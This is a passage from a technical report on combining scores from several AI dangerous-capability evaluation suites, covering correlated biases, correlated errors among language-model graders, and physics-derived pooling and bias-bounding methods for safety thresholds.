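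Canonero and Cowan (2024), in *Correlated Systematic Uncertainties and Errors-on-Errors in Measurement Combinations*, put these pieces together in one formula. In this report's notation, the covariance between suites i and j is

C_ij = V_ij + Σ_s ρ_ij,s × t_i,s × t_j,s

where V_ij is the covariance of their chance errors, t_i,s is the typical size of the bias that source s causes in suite i, and ρ_ij,s is the correlation for that source. Canonero and Cowan used it to combine 15 measurements of the top quark's mass from two detectors at CERN, and got an uncertainty of 0.33 GeV. Treating the 15 as independent would have given about 0.25.

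The correlations also have to be consistent with one another. Suppose the analyst sets ρ to 0.9 for suites A and B, 0.9 for B and C, and 0 for A and C. These values are impossible together, because the first two imply a correlation of at least 0.62 between A and C. With impossible values, the formula can give a negative variance. The analyst can avoid this problem by building every bias from common and separate parts.

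### What correlation does to an average

Take n suites whose biases all have typical size t and the same correlation ρ for every pair. The variance of their average bias is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances, each equal to t², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρt², so

Var(average bias) = [n t² + n(n − 1)ρt²] / n² = t²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The variance rises from t²/n at ρ = 0 to t² at ρ = 1. For the nine suites with a typical bias of 8 points, a correlation of 0.2 raises the error from 2.7 to 4.3 points, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 6.0.

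Dividing t² by this variance gives the effective number, the number of independent suites that would do as well:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.25, the average of a thousand suites is less accurate than the average of four independent ones, and if t is 8, the error of the thousand-suite average stays above 4 points.

When different sources have different correlations, the analyst can apply the variance formula to each source and add the results. The table below does this for the nine suites, assuming that they share a harness, their graders are partly alike and their tasks are unrelated. The sizes are illustrative.

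| Source of bias | Typical size (points) | ρ | Variance, one suite | Variance, average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 6 | 1 | 36 | 36 |
| Grader | 4 | 0.4 | 16 | 7.5 |
| Tasks | 3.5 | 0 | 12 | 1.3 |
| All | 8 | 0.66 | 64 | 44.8 |

The average of the nine suites has a bias error of √44.8, or 6.7 points, about the same as 1.4 independent suites would give. Adding nine more suites of the same kind would reduce the error only to 6.6 points, while running the original nine in three unrelated harnesses, three suites to each, would reduce it to 4.6. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore look for the largest shared source of bias and vary it.

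### How far language-model graders err together

Evidence on ρ is thin for most sources of bias. The best-studied source is the language-model grader, or "judge", because researchers can give many judges the same answers and compare their mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges on 1,000 items. For each item, a judge decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every item, and the answer most of them chose counted as correct. The average correlation of errors between pairs of judges was 0.391, which gave the nine judges an effective number of 2.18. The first five alone had an effective number of 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time,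 and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

Some of those shared errors may be reasonable answers. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which the human annotators disagreed most, and a judge that sides with a large minority of people counts as wrong. But shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement brought the average correlation down to 0.06, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result.

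Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. The ten judges were five open-weight models, each used with two styles of prompt. On the 1,133 pairs that all ten could decide, the average correlation between judges was 0.206 and the effective number of judges was 3.51.

Hossain and colleagues found that changing the model family, the prompt or the training seed did not reliably make judges' errors independent. Judges with the same prompt style were no more alike in their errors than judges with different ones. Errors from judges in the same family were slightly less correlated than others on the main dataset, but 0.19 more correlated on a second. Even on the second dataset, the ten judges had an effective number of only 3.36. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation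 of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second one raised the effective number by 0.11.

The more accurate judges made more similar errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and averaged 92% accuracy on 400 of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. The correlation between the errors of frontier and open-weight judges was only about 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to a group of six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.88 to 3.83. However, a higher effective number does not guarantee a more accurate verdict. The majority vote of this mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

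Different types of grader can make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The judges scored 5,003 submission-criterion pairs that people had already scored. When one decision model, Jev, was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The Decider's similarity to the language models is less surprising because it is a fine-tuned language model.

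None of these experiments used dangerous-capability tasks. Their results matter most for biology suites, where language models often grade free-text answers, and much less for cyber suites where a program checks whether the model captured a flag.

### Shared mistakes and shared biases

The correlations above are between graders' mistakes on individual items. Pooling the suites' estimates requires the correlation between the biases of whole suites, and either correlation can be high when the other is low.

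Suppose two graders check the same 1,000 attempts and each wrongly passes 50 failures, but never the same ones. Their errors have a correlation of −0.05, yet both graders inflate the score by 5 points. If they instead make the same 100 mistakes, wrongly passing 50 failures and wrongly failing 50 successes, their errors have a correlation of 1, but the mistakes cancel and neither score is biased. Kohli's measure records only whether a judge was wrong, not in which direction, so it can't be used to distinguish errors that inflate a score from errors that cancel.

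Mistakes on individual items become a bias in the suite's score when they mostly go in one direction. If q_ik is the share of attempts of kind k in suite i, and d_k is the grader's average signed error on that kind (the proportion wrongly passed minus the proportion wrongly failed), then the grader's contribution to the suite's bias is

b_i = Σ_k q_ik × d_k.

Suppose two different graders each pass 20% of laboratory protocols that read fluently but would not work. If such protocols make up half the attempts in one suite and a quarter in another, the graders inflate the scores by 10 and 5 percentage points. The biases are correlated even though the suites share no tasks, because both graders make the same mistake and both suites contain answers that trigger it.

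In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at 71 models answering multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, marking the other models' answers against its own. Wrong answers got full marks when the judge had made the same mistake, so judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because they sometimes marked correct answers wrong. Two suites that use older models to grade a new frontier model could therefore both score it too low, even if the graders come from different companies.

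Rao and Callison-Burch also found that, on six of the seven sets of submissions with graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower scores on average than people did. The direction of a bias is closer to what pooling needs than any item-level correlation. But the same direction can't be assumed to hold for other suites, since the automated judge in *FUSE* scored answers about 20 points higher than experts did.

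If two suites use the same grader model and similar rubrics, the grader's ρ should be close to 1. If the grader models differ, the item-level results are a good reason not to set ρ to zero, but they don't show what the right value is. An analyst could try 0.5 and check how much the pooled range changes at 0 and at 1.

### Why full correlation is not always the cautious choice

If ρ is unknown, assuming that it is 1 is safe for suites with equal errors, because the variance formula is largest at that value, but it can make the pooled uncertainty far too small when the errors are unequal.

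The trouble comes from the weights. Let s₁ and s₂ be the total errors of two suites, each combining σ and t as √(σ² + t²). The standard method, called the best linear unbiased estimate, chooses the weights that give the smallest variance:

w₁ = (s₂² − ρs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂), with w₂ = 1 − w₁.

The variance of the result is s₁²s₂²(1 − ρ²) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂). In *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements*, Valassi and Chierici (2013) combine two measurements, 99 ± 4 and 101 ± 8, with a correlation of 0.875. The table shows their result and the results for other correlations.

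| ρ | Weight of 99 ± 4 | Weight of 101 ± 8 | Average | Stated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 99.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 99.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.875 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 98.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 97.0 | 0 |

Once the assumed correlation ρ exceeds s₁/s₂, which is 0.5 here, the less precise measurement gets a negative weight. The average then lies below both measurements, and the stated error shrinks as ρ rises.

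This reasoning is sound if the inputs are right. A correlation of 1 with errors of 4 and 8 means that the error in the less precise measurement is always exactly twice the error in the more precise one. The difference between the two measurements, 2, must then equal the error in the more precise one, and subtracting it from 99 gives exactly 97. But the argument depends on knowing that the ratio is exactly two, and analysts who pool AI evaluations have guessed their allowances for bias. If the bias were the same size in both suites, the average would keep all of it, yet its stated error would be zero.

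*Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (Lista, 2016) treats a negative weight as a sign that the analyst needs to determine the correlation accurately. Analysts can rarely do this when pooling capability estimates, so a negative weight is a reason to choose the weights another way.

### Rules for an unknown correlation

The Heavy Flavor Averaging Group picks the correlation that makes the uncertainty as large as possible. For two measurements, *Averages of b-hadron, c-hadron, and τ-lepton properties as of 2023* gives this as ρ = min(s₁/s₂, s₂/s₁). The less precise measurement then has no effect on the average. In the example, ρ is 0.5 and the average is 99 ± 4. If the analyst applies the rule to the total errors of more than two suites, the covariance of each pair becomes the smaller of the two variances, and the most precise suite again gets all the weight.

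The Flavour Lattice Averaging Group, which averages results from simulations of the strong nuclear force, keeps the correlation out of the weights. *FLAG Review 2024* assumes a correlation of 100% for any source of error that two calculations may share, and estimates the covariances with a method from the physicist Michael Schmelling. In *Averaging Measurements with Hidden Correlations and Asymmetric Errors*, Schmelling recommends weighting each result by 1/s², as if the results were independent, and including the correlations only when calculating the error of the average. He argues that these weights, though not optimal, usually lose little precision. Because they are always positive and don't depend on the correlation, a higher correlation can only increase the error, so ρ = 1 is the cautious choice here. If the whole error is shared, the example gives an average of 99.4 with an error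 of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8.

Setting ρ = 1 in the matrix formula for the weights causes another problem, because a matrix of fully correlated errors has no inverse. Charles, Descotes-Genon and colleagues (2016), in *Modelling theoretical uncertainties in phenomenological analyses for particle physics*, compare several substitutes for the inverse. The common Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse gives the worse measurement more weight, with two-thirds going to 101 ± 8 in this example. The substitute that Charles and colleagues prefer reproduces Schmelling's weights.

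Engineers who combine data from networks of sensors have the same difficulty, because two sensors may unknowingly pass on the same information. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced covariance intersection for this purpose in 1997. For two estimates of one number, it calculates

1/P = ω/s₁² + (1 − ω)/s₂²

where P is the variance of the result and ω is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst chooses. The estimates get weights of Pω/s₁² and P(1 − ω)/s₂². *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* calls an estimator conservative if the uncertainty it reports is never smaller than the actual one, and covariance intersection meets this condition for every possible correlation. With ω = 0.5, the example gives 99.4 ± 5.1.

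The usual choice is the ω that makes the result most precise. For a single number, this always gives all the weight to the more precise estimate, so the answer is again 99 ± 4. Covariance intersection does better when the estimates cover several quantities and each is precise about a different one. It could help combine profiles of several capabilities, but for a single θ it has no advantage over reporting the most precise suite's estimate.

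For capability estimates, Schmelling's weights are usually the better choice, even though they give an error of 4.8, compared with 4 from the best suite alone. The best suite is the one with the smallest total error, and much of that error is an allowance that the analyst guessed. Changing one guess from 4 points to 5 could shift all the weight to a different suite and move the estimate across a decision threshold, whereas Schmelling's weights would change only gradually. The analyst should set ρ to 1 for sources that the suites clearly share, and use the evidence for the rest. All of these rules assume the allowances are correct, so if every t is half what it should be, the pooled range will be too narrow even with the most cautious ρ.

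## Treating the biases as random errors

The simplest way to pool the suites is to treat each bias as a random error whose standard deviation is the allowance t. Charles and colleagues call this the "naive Gaussian" approach and describe it as the most common procedure in particle physics phenomenology, the field that compares theories with data. With several suites, this approach usually gives a narrower range than the alternatives, so an analyst needs to know when the narrower range is justified.

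### Adding in quadrature

After correcting each figure for any known bias, the analyst combines the two errors of each suite by adding their squares, which physicists call adding in quadrature:

s_i² = σ_i² + t_i².

Each suite then gets the weight w_i = 1/s_i², and the pooled estimate is

θ̂ = Σ w_i x_i / Σ w_i, with an error of 1/√(Σ w_i).

*Statistics*, a review chapter for the Particle Data Group (Cowan and Lista, 2025), gives this error for independent measurements with known variances. Here the biases may be related, and the variances depend on t, which is a guess. The allowance t must also be the typical size of a bias. If t is instead a maximum, and every value between −t and +t is equally likely, the analyst should divide it by √3 before using it.

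The table applies the method to three made-up suites.

| Suite | Score | σ | t | s² | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 2 | 6 | 40 | 32.8% |
| B | 60 | 4 | 3 | 25 | 52.6% |
| C | 63 | 3 | 9 | 90 | 14.6% |

The pooled estimate is 57.8 with an error of 3.6 points. If the analyst had ignored the biases and weighted by 1/σ², suite A would have received 59% of the weight only because its chance error is the smallest, and the stated error would have been 1.5 points.

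The 3.6 points combine 2.2 from chance and 2.8 from bias, added in quadrature. The bias part is smaller than the smallest allowance in the table, which is 3 points for suite B. Charles and colleagues point out that adding biases in quadrature can have this effect. Such a small figure makes sense only if the suites' biases tend to offset one another.

With n equal suites, the weights add up to n/(σ² + t²), so the error of the average is √(σ²/n + t²/n), and the bias part of it is t/√n. For nine suites with σ = 3 and t = 8, the error is 2.8 points, as calculated earlier. With 73 suites it would fall to 1 point, even though each suite has a typical error of more than 8 points.

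### Estimating the size of the biases from the spread

Random-effects pooling, which medical researchers use to combine clinical trials, estimates the allowance for bias from the results instead of guessing it. It assumes that the suites' biases come from a distribution with mean zero and an unknown variance τ², called the between-suite variance.

If every suite has the same σ, the results should vary around their average with a variance of σ² + τ². The analyst calculates the sample variance S² and subtracts the part due to chance:

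τ̂² = S² − σ², or zero if this is negative.

Suppose five suites, each with a σ of 3, give 48, 55, 57, 61 and 69. Their average is 58 and their sample variance S² is 60. Subtracting σ², which is 9, gives a τ̂² of 51, so the typical bias is about 7.1 points. The standard error of the average is √(60/5), or about 3.5 points.

When the suites have different σ's, the analyst gives each a provisional weight v_i = 1/σ_i², with V = Σ v_i, and calculates the weighted average x̄ and

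Q = Σ v_i (x_i − x̄)².

Chance alone would make Q equal to n − 1 on average. Biases add τ²(V − Σ v_i²/V) to that figure, so the estimate is

τ̂² = (Q − (n − 1)) / (V − Σ v_i²/V),

again with zero as the minimum. The final weights are 1/(σ_i² + τ̂²). A large τ̂² makes them nearly equal, because more tasks do little for a suite whose main problem is bias. (The scale factor that physicists apply to conflicting results multiplies every error by the same number and so leaves the weights alone.)

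A handful of suites gives a poor estimate of τ. Assuming normal distributions, the five results above give a 95% range for τ of about 3.5 to 22 points. The interval for the average should therefore use a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96, which widens it from ±6.8 to ±9.6 points.

### Why a shared bias leaves no trace in the spread

Random-effects pooling has a more serious problem, which more suites cannot solve. Write each bias as b_i = c + r_i, where c is common to all the suites and r_i belongs to suite i alone. Subtracting the average from a result gives

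x_i − x̄ = (r_i − r̄) + (e_i − ē).

The common part c appears in both x_i and x̄, so it cancels in x_i − x̄. S² and Q depend only on these differences, so they would be the same whether c were zero or 30 points. If the biases have a typical size t and a correlation ρ, then τ̂² estimates (1 − ρ)t² and leaves out the shared variance, ρt².

For the nine suites with a ρ of 0.5, the method would give an error of about √((9 + 32)/9), or 2.1 points. The real error is 6.0 points, so the 95% interval would contain the true value only about half the time. Schmelling shows that a common covariance also lowers the expected value of χ², the usual measure of disagreement between results. Suites that share a large bias can therefore look unusually consistent.

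### Hierarchical models for AI evaluations

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, applies a more elaborate version of random-effects pooling to AI tests. It fits hierarchical models in which tasks belong to subdomains, subdomains belong to domains, and each level has its own variance. In the simplest example, the number of correct answers in domain j follows a binomial distribution with success probability p_j, and the log-odds of p_j come from a normal distribution shared by all domains. Through partial pooling, the model pulls each domain's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly where data are scarce.

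Luettgau and colleagues applied a hierarchical model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Claude scored about 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to span both. An analyst pooling suites would want the same behaviour, because a suite with five times as many tasks shouldn't get five times the weight if its bias is just as large.

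The worked examples have terms for the model, domain, subdomain, task, difficulty and reasoning effort, but none for the harness or the grader. Luettgau and colleagues say the framework can estimate the effects of different harnesses, also called agent scaffolds. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents a separate framework for checking how reliable language-model graders are while answering the main research question.

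Adding a harness term helps only if the evaluators have run some of the same tasks in more than one harness. Even then, the data show only how the harnesses differ, not how far the best of them falls short of full elicitation. If all the suites use one harness, its effect is a common bias, and no fitting procedure can separate it from θ. When only some suites are biased, partial pooling can make the estimate from a small, unbiased suite worse by pulling it towards the average of the biased ones.

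The prior, the distribution that the analyst assumes before seeing the data, also needs care. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for the spread between domains is a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points for scores near 50%. An analyst who used the same prior for the spread between suites would be assuming that biases are small, and a few suites might not provide enough evidence to correct that assumption.

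### Composite capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b))),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Each benchmark also has its own noise level. The formula has no term for the harness, the grader or the source of the score.

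Biases still affect the fit, and where they end up depends on which scores they touch:

- A strict grader that lowers every model's score on one benchmark makes the benchmark look harder. This raises D_b and does little harm to comparisons between models.
- A harness that suits one model badly on one benchmark adds to the noise. The fit treats this noise as independent between benchmarks, just as quadrature does.
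- Weak elicitation of one model on many benchmarks lowers C_m itself, and the published interval doesn't allow for it.

The last case is the dangerous one for capability estimates, and the data do not rule it out. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier fit to 1,324 scores from 179 models. They say that outside sources generally do not use the same scaffold for different models on a benchmark, and that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold and the computing budget.

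Epoch AI deals with some biases before fitting. According to its *Included benchmarks*, it takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as thinking effort. This reduces the bias from weak elicitation, although choosing the highest of several noisy scores adds a small upward bias. Epoch AI also rescales scores on the first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, because at least 40% of its problems had errors. Developers may publish only their most flattering results, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that it counters this with its own tests and independent leaderboards.

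Ho and colleagues also point out that if someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves, the fit gives its questions roughly double the weight. The two halves share every bias of the original, but the method counts them as separate evidence. The same thing happens when an analyst enters two variants of one cyber suite as two suites.

An index of this kind also has no absolute scale. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. A bias that affected all models on all benchmarks equally would not show up. That is acceptable for ranking models, but a safety threshold usually refers to a model's absolute capability.

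*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a similar index and reports a single residual standard deviation for all benchmarks. It is 0.449 on the log-odds scale, or about 11 percentage points for a score near 50%. This is a useful but rough check on a guessed t, because the residuals include real differences between models' strengths as well as biases, and leave out anything the benchmarks have in common.

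### The case for the method

Quadrature needs only a score, a σ and a t for each suite, and the arithmetic fits in a small spreadsheet, so anyone can check the result or try a different allowance.

It is also associative, so averaging in stages gives the same answer as averaging everything at once. Suites A and B in the table combine to 56.9 ± 3.9, and averaging that result with suite C gives 57.8 ± 3.6, as before. An institute could therefore publish one pooled figure for its own suites, and other analysts could later add their own estimates without needing the institute's individual suite results.

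This property depends on the biases being independent. If A and C shared a harness, the second stage would give the wrong result, because 56.9 ± 3.9 doesn't show how much of the error came from A's harness. Random-effects pooling also isn't associative if the analyst re-estimates τ² at each stage.

A suite's bias doesn't vary from run to run, so giving it a standard deviation needs a philosophical defence. Cowan and Lista distinguish two meanings of probability. In frequentist statistics, it is the long-run frequency of an outcome in a repeatable experiment. In Bayesian statistics, it expresses a degree of belief, so an analyst can assign a distribution to a fixed number that nobody knows.

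Krystek (2010), in *Bayesian theory of systematic measurement deviations*, makes this case for physical measurement. In one example, similar to Barlow's steel ruler, an experimenter measures a metal rod and knows only the lowest and highest temperatures that a thermometer recorded. The temperature during the measurement was a single fixed value, but Krystek represents the experimenter's knowledge of it with a uniform distribution between the two readings. He then subtracts the expected deviation from the measurement and adds the deviation's uncertainty in quadrature.

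Krystek also gives a formula for leaving a known deviation uncorrected, which adds the square of the deviation to the variance. For one suite, this only makes the uncertainty larger than necessary. The earlier bias of between −8 and 0 points leaves a typical error of 2.3 points after correction and √(2.3² + 4²), or 4.6, without it. Applying the second figure to nine such suites would be a bad mistake, because quadrature would reduce 4.6 to 1.5 points while the average would still be about 4 points too low.

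### Repeated calculations, and what the prior must contain

Charles and colleagues reject the frequentist version of the method. They argue that treating a theoretical uncertainty as a random error requires imagining that repeated calculations of the same quantity scatter around the exact value. In Barlow's example of a theoretical uncertainty, repeated calculations all give the same result.

Their objection applies equally to AI evaluations. Rerunning a suite reproduces its bias, so a relevant repetition would require a new team to build a new suite, and nothing guarantees that the results from such teams would scatter around θ. If θ is the most a model can do, limited budgets and imperfect harnesses push every team's estimate down, and the average across a thousand teams could still be too low.

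Charles and colleagues accept that treating the biases as random errors is natural for a Bayesian, but they see no strong argument for any particular distribution, and a normal one is mainly convenient. Fichet and Moreau (2015) partly justify the normal distribution in *Anatomy of the Higgs fits*, where they found that many separate theoretical uncertainties about the Higgs boson combined into a nearly normal distribution. The biases in a table should combine in the same way if it has several independent rows of similar size, but not if the harness accounts for most of the total.

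The Bayesian defence works well for a single suite. With several suites, the analyst needs a joint prior for the biases, and adding them in quadrature assumes they are independent. With 100 suites and a t of 8, independence implies 95% confidence that the average bias is within 1.6 points of zero. An analyst who can't tell whether any one suite is 8 points too high or too low has no obvious grounds for such confidence about their average. Fichet and Moreau note that adding errors in quadrature assumes normal distributions and neglects correlations, for Bayesians and frequentists alike. In their own fits, including the correlations significantly shifted the best estimates of the Higgs boson's couplings.

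An analyst can avoid the problem with a prior that splits each bias into a common part c and a separate part, as the correlated-bias formula does. Adding more suites then reduces the uncertainty from the separate parts. But the results give information only about the sum θ + c, so an analyst with no prior information about θ stays as uncertain about c as before.

The Bayesian version avoids the objection only if its prior allows the biases to be correlated. But then it is much less appealing, because the estimate depends mainly on the variance of c, which comes entirely from the analyst's judgment.

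### When the treatment is right

Treating the biases as independent random errors is right when there are many suites, separate teams built them without shared parts, and their remaining errors are as likely to be positive as negative.

The number of suites matters most for the random-effects version. With 30 suites and the same spread as in the five-suite example, the 95% range for τ would narrow to about 5.4 to 10 points, but few dangerous capabilities have close to 30 separate suites that estimate the same θ.

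Independence is hard to achieve because language-model graders from different companies often make the same mistakes. The choice of tasks can bias an estimate in either direction, since the tasks may or may not happen to suit the model. Elicitation usually draws out less than the model can do, so it is much more likely to bias the estimate downward than upward unless the analyst has first corrected for the shortfall.

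Public suites for cyber and biological risks rarely meet all of these conditions, but individual rows of the bias table may, and the analyst can use quadrature only for those rows. In the earlier nine-suite example, the analyst can use quadrature for the unrelated tasks but has to include the shared harness's 6 points in full in the final range.

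## Bounding the biases

If an analyst has no grounds for treating the suites' biases as independent, they can assume less by treating t as the maximum size of a bias instead of its typical size. The final range must then allow for every bias between −t and +t.

### The Rfit method

The best-known version comes from the CKMfitter group, physicists who estimate the constants that govern how quarks change from one type into another. Many of their inputs depend on calculations of the strong nuclear force whose errors nobody can measure. Höcker, Lacker and colleagues set out the group's method in *A New Approach to a Global Fit of the CKM Matrix* (2001) and named it Rfit, short for "range fit".

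For each possible value of θ, Rfit uses whichever permitted bias best reconciles that value with the suite's score x. The test statistic T measures the disagreement that remains:

T(θ) = 0, if |x − θ| ≤ t

T(θ) = ((|x − θ| − t) / σ)², otherwise.

T is zero for every θ within t of the score, because a permitted bias could account for the whole difference. Beyond that, chance must account for the rest of the difference, and T rises with the square of that remainder. The 95% range includes every θ for which T is below 3.84 (1.96²), so it extends t + 1.96σ on either side of the score. For a suite with σ = 3 and t = 8, that is ±13.9 points.

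Bounding a bias sets only its limits, without giving every value between them equal probability. Höcker and colleagues write that the possible values "are not distributed at all". The difference matters when an analyst averages several suites. If nine independent biases each had a uniform distribution between −8 and +8, their average would be within about 3 points of zero 95% of the time, but if the analyst knows only the limits, the average bias could be as large as 8 points.

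Höcker and colleagues admit that the limits come from judgment and that, if no θ fits the results, the method doesn't show which limit is wrong or by how much. For the second problem, they offer a softer version, ERfit, in which a bias b can exceed its limit t, but doing so adds (b² − t²) / (0.8t)² to T. With a limit of 8 points, a bias of 12 adds about 2. The fit then shows which biases had to exceed their limits, and by how much.

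### An interval for one suite

Charles and colleagues get a slightly narrower range from the same assumption. For a given θ and a given bias, they calculate the probability that chance would put a score at least as far from θ as the observed one. They repeat this for every permitted bias and keep the largest probability as the p-value. If d is the distance |x − θ| and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the result is

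p(θ) = 1 − Φ((d − t)/σ) + Φ((−d − t)/σ).

*Confidence Intervals for Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Analysis* (2019) shows that the largest probability always comes from a bias at the edge of its range, so only the limit t appears in the formula. The 95% interval includes every θ with a p-value above 0.05. When t is at least as large as σ, the formula's last term is negligible and the interval's half-width is about t + 1.645σ.

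The multiplier falls from 1.96 to 1.645 because a large bias pushes the score in one direction. If the bias is +t, the interval will almost never fall entirely below the true value, so the full 5% chance of a miss can go to the case where it falls entirely above.

Economists use the same interval when they estimate the effect of a policy without an experiment. They may have to assume, for example, that two regions would have followed the same trend without the policy. No data can confirm this, so they set a limit, t, on the resulting bias. The half-width of their "bias-aware" interval is σ × cv(t/σ), where σ is the standard error and cv(m) is the 95th percentile of the absolute value of a normal variable with mean m and standard deviation 1. It is 1.96 when m is 0, 2.18 when m is 0.5 and 2.65 when m is 1. *Bias-robust causal inference for panel data* (2026) attributes this form to Armstrong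 and Kolesár, but reports the simpler t + 1.96σ because the bias limit accounts for almost all of its intervals' width.

For the suite with σ = 3 and t = 8, the fixed-range interval is ±12.9 points. Combining σ and t in quadrature gives ±1.96 × √(3² + 8²), or ±16.7 points. Which interval is wider depends on the confidence level.

| Confidence level | Bounding | Quadrature |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | ±9.4 | ±8.5 |
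| 95% | ±12.9 | ±16.7 |
| 99.7% | ±16.3 | ±25.6 |

Quadrature treats 8 points as a standard deviation, so at high confidence it allows for biases of 16 or even 24 points, whereas bounding never allows for more than 8. Charles and colleagues found the same pattern in a disagreement between theory and experiment over the muon's magnetism, which was 3.6 standard deviations with quadrature and 4.0 with bounding.

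The comparison is not quite fair because it treats 8 as both a maximum and a typical size. If 8 is the maximum and every size up to it is equally likely, quadrature should use 8/√3, or 4.6 points, which shrinks its 95% interval to ±10.8. If 8 is a typical size, the maximum must be larger, and a limit of 16 points would widen the bounded interval to ±20.9. Bounding therefore usually gives the wider interval when t is defined carefully, even for one suite.

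### When the limit is wrong

The 95% guarantee holds only if the true bias is within the limit, t. If the analyst sets t at 8 and the bias is really 16, the bounded interval of ±12.9 will contain θ only about 15% of the time, compared with 60% for the quadrature interval of ±16.7. Charles and colleagues ran simulations with t at three times σ and a true bias of three times t. The fixed-range interval, with a nominal coverage of 95%, essentially never contained the true value, and the quadrature interval contained it only 0.35% of the time. They also consider a range that widens with the confidence level.

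Some biases in the table have a true maximum, as worked out earlier for leaked answers and unscoreable attempts. After centring the correction, the analyst can bound these biases with confidence.

Harness effects have no such limit. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, an analyst who had seen only the first nine models might have set a maximum of 10 points, but the tenth model's scores differed by 39. Unless someone has checked that the harness works properly with the model being tested, a credible maximum may be too large to be useful.

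The analyst should also choose the limits before looking at the scores to be pooled. *Functional-Specific Information Borrowing under Limited Overlap* (2026) warns that the guarantee no longer follows if the analyst estimates the limits from the same outcomes or uses those outcomes to choose the weights.

### How far below a threshold a model must be

Bounding the bias leaves uncertainty that more data can't reduce. Suppose the decision threshold is 60, the bias is at most t = 8 in either direction, and there is no random error. A model whose true value is 45 would score 53 if the suite's bias were +8. The interval would then run from 45 to 61, so the analyst could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Only a model with a true value below 44 is sure to get an interval entirely below the threshold.

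Freeman (2026), in *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals*, calls this region a "dead zone". It extends twice the bias limit on either side of the threshold, because the suite may be wrong by the full limit and the interval must then allow for the same amount again. Freeman proves that the loss is caused by the guarantee itself, not by a poor choice of interval, and recommends publishing the width of the dead zone alongside the result. This is good advice for a safety threshold, because the developer then knows in advance that, with an allowance of 8 points, the suite may be unable to clear a model that is really 15 points below the threshold.

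### Pooling several suites

With several suites, the bias of the weighted average is Σ w_i b_i, where the weights w_i add up to 1. If every bias can reach its limit in the same direction at once, the largest possible bias of the average is

t_avg = Σ w_i t_i.

The allowances therefore add linearly. The chance errors still combine in quadrature, so σ_avg = √(Σ w_i² σ_i²). The 95% half-width is about t_avg + 1.645σ_avg.

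Zou and Ding (2026), in *Bias-aware meta-analysis*, propose this approach for pooling medical and other studies. They assume each study has a fixed, unknown bias within a common limit. They keep the ordinary average, weighted by 1/σ_i², and change only the multiplier for the interval. The table shows the results when all suites have σ = 3 and t = 8.

| Suites averaged | Quadrature, independent biases | Bounding, linear addition |
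|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±16.7 | ±12.9 |
| 3 | ±9.7 | ±10.8 |
| 9 | ±5.6 | ±9.6 |
| 100 | ±1.7 | ±8.5 |

Bounding becomes the more cautious method at three suites, and its interval never shrinks below 8 points.

Zou and Ding also calculate the smallest bias limit that would overturn a conclusion. If the nine suites average 45 and the threshold is 60, the upper end of the range stays below 60 as long as t is less than 60 − 45 − 1.6, or 13.4 points. A reader who distrusts the analyst's figure of 8 can judge whether a shared bias of 13.4 points or more is plausible.

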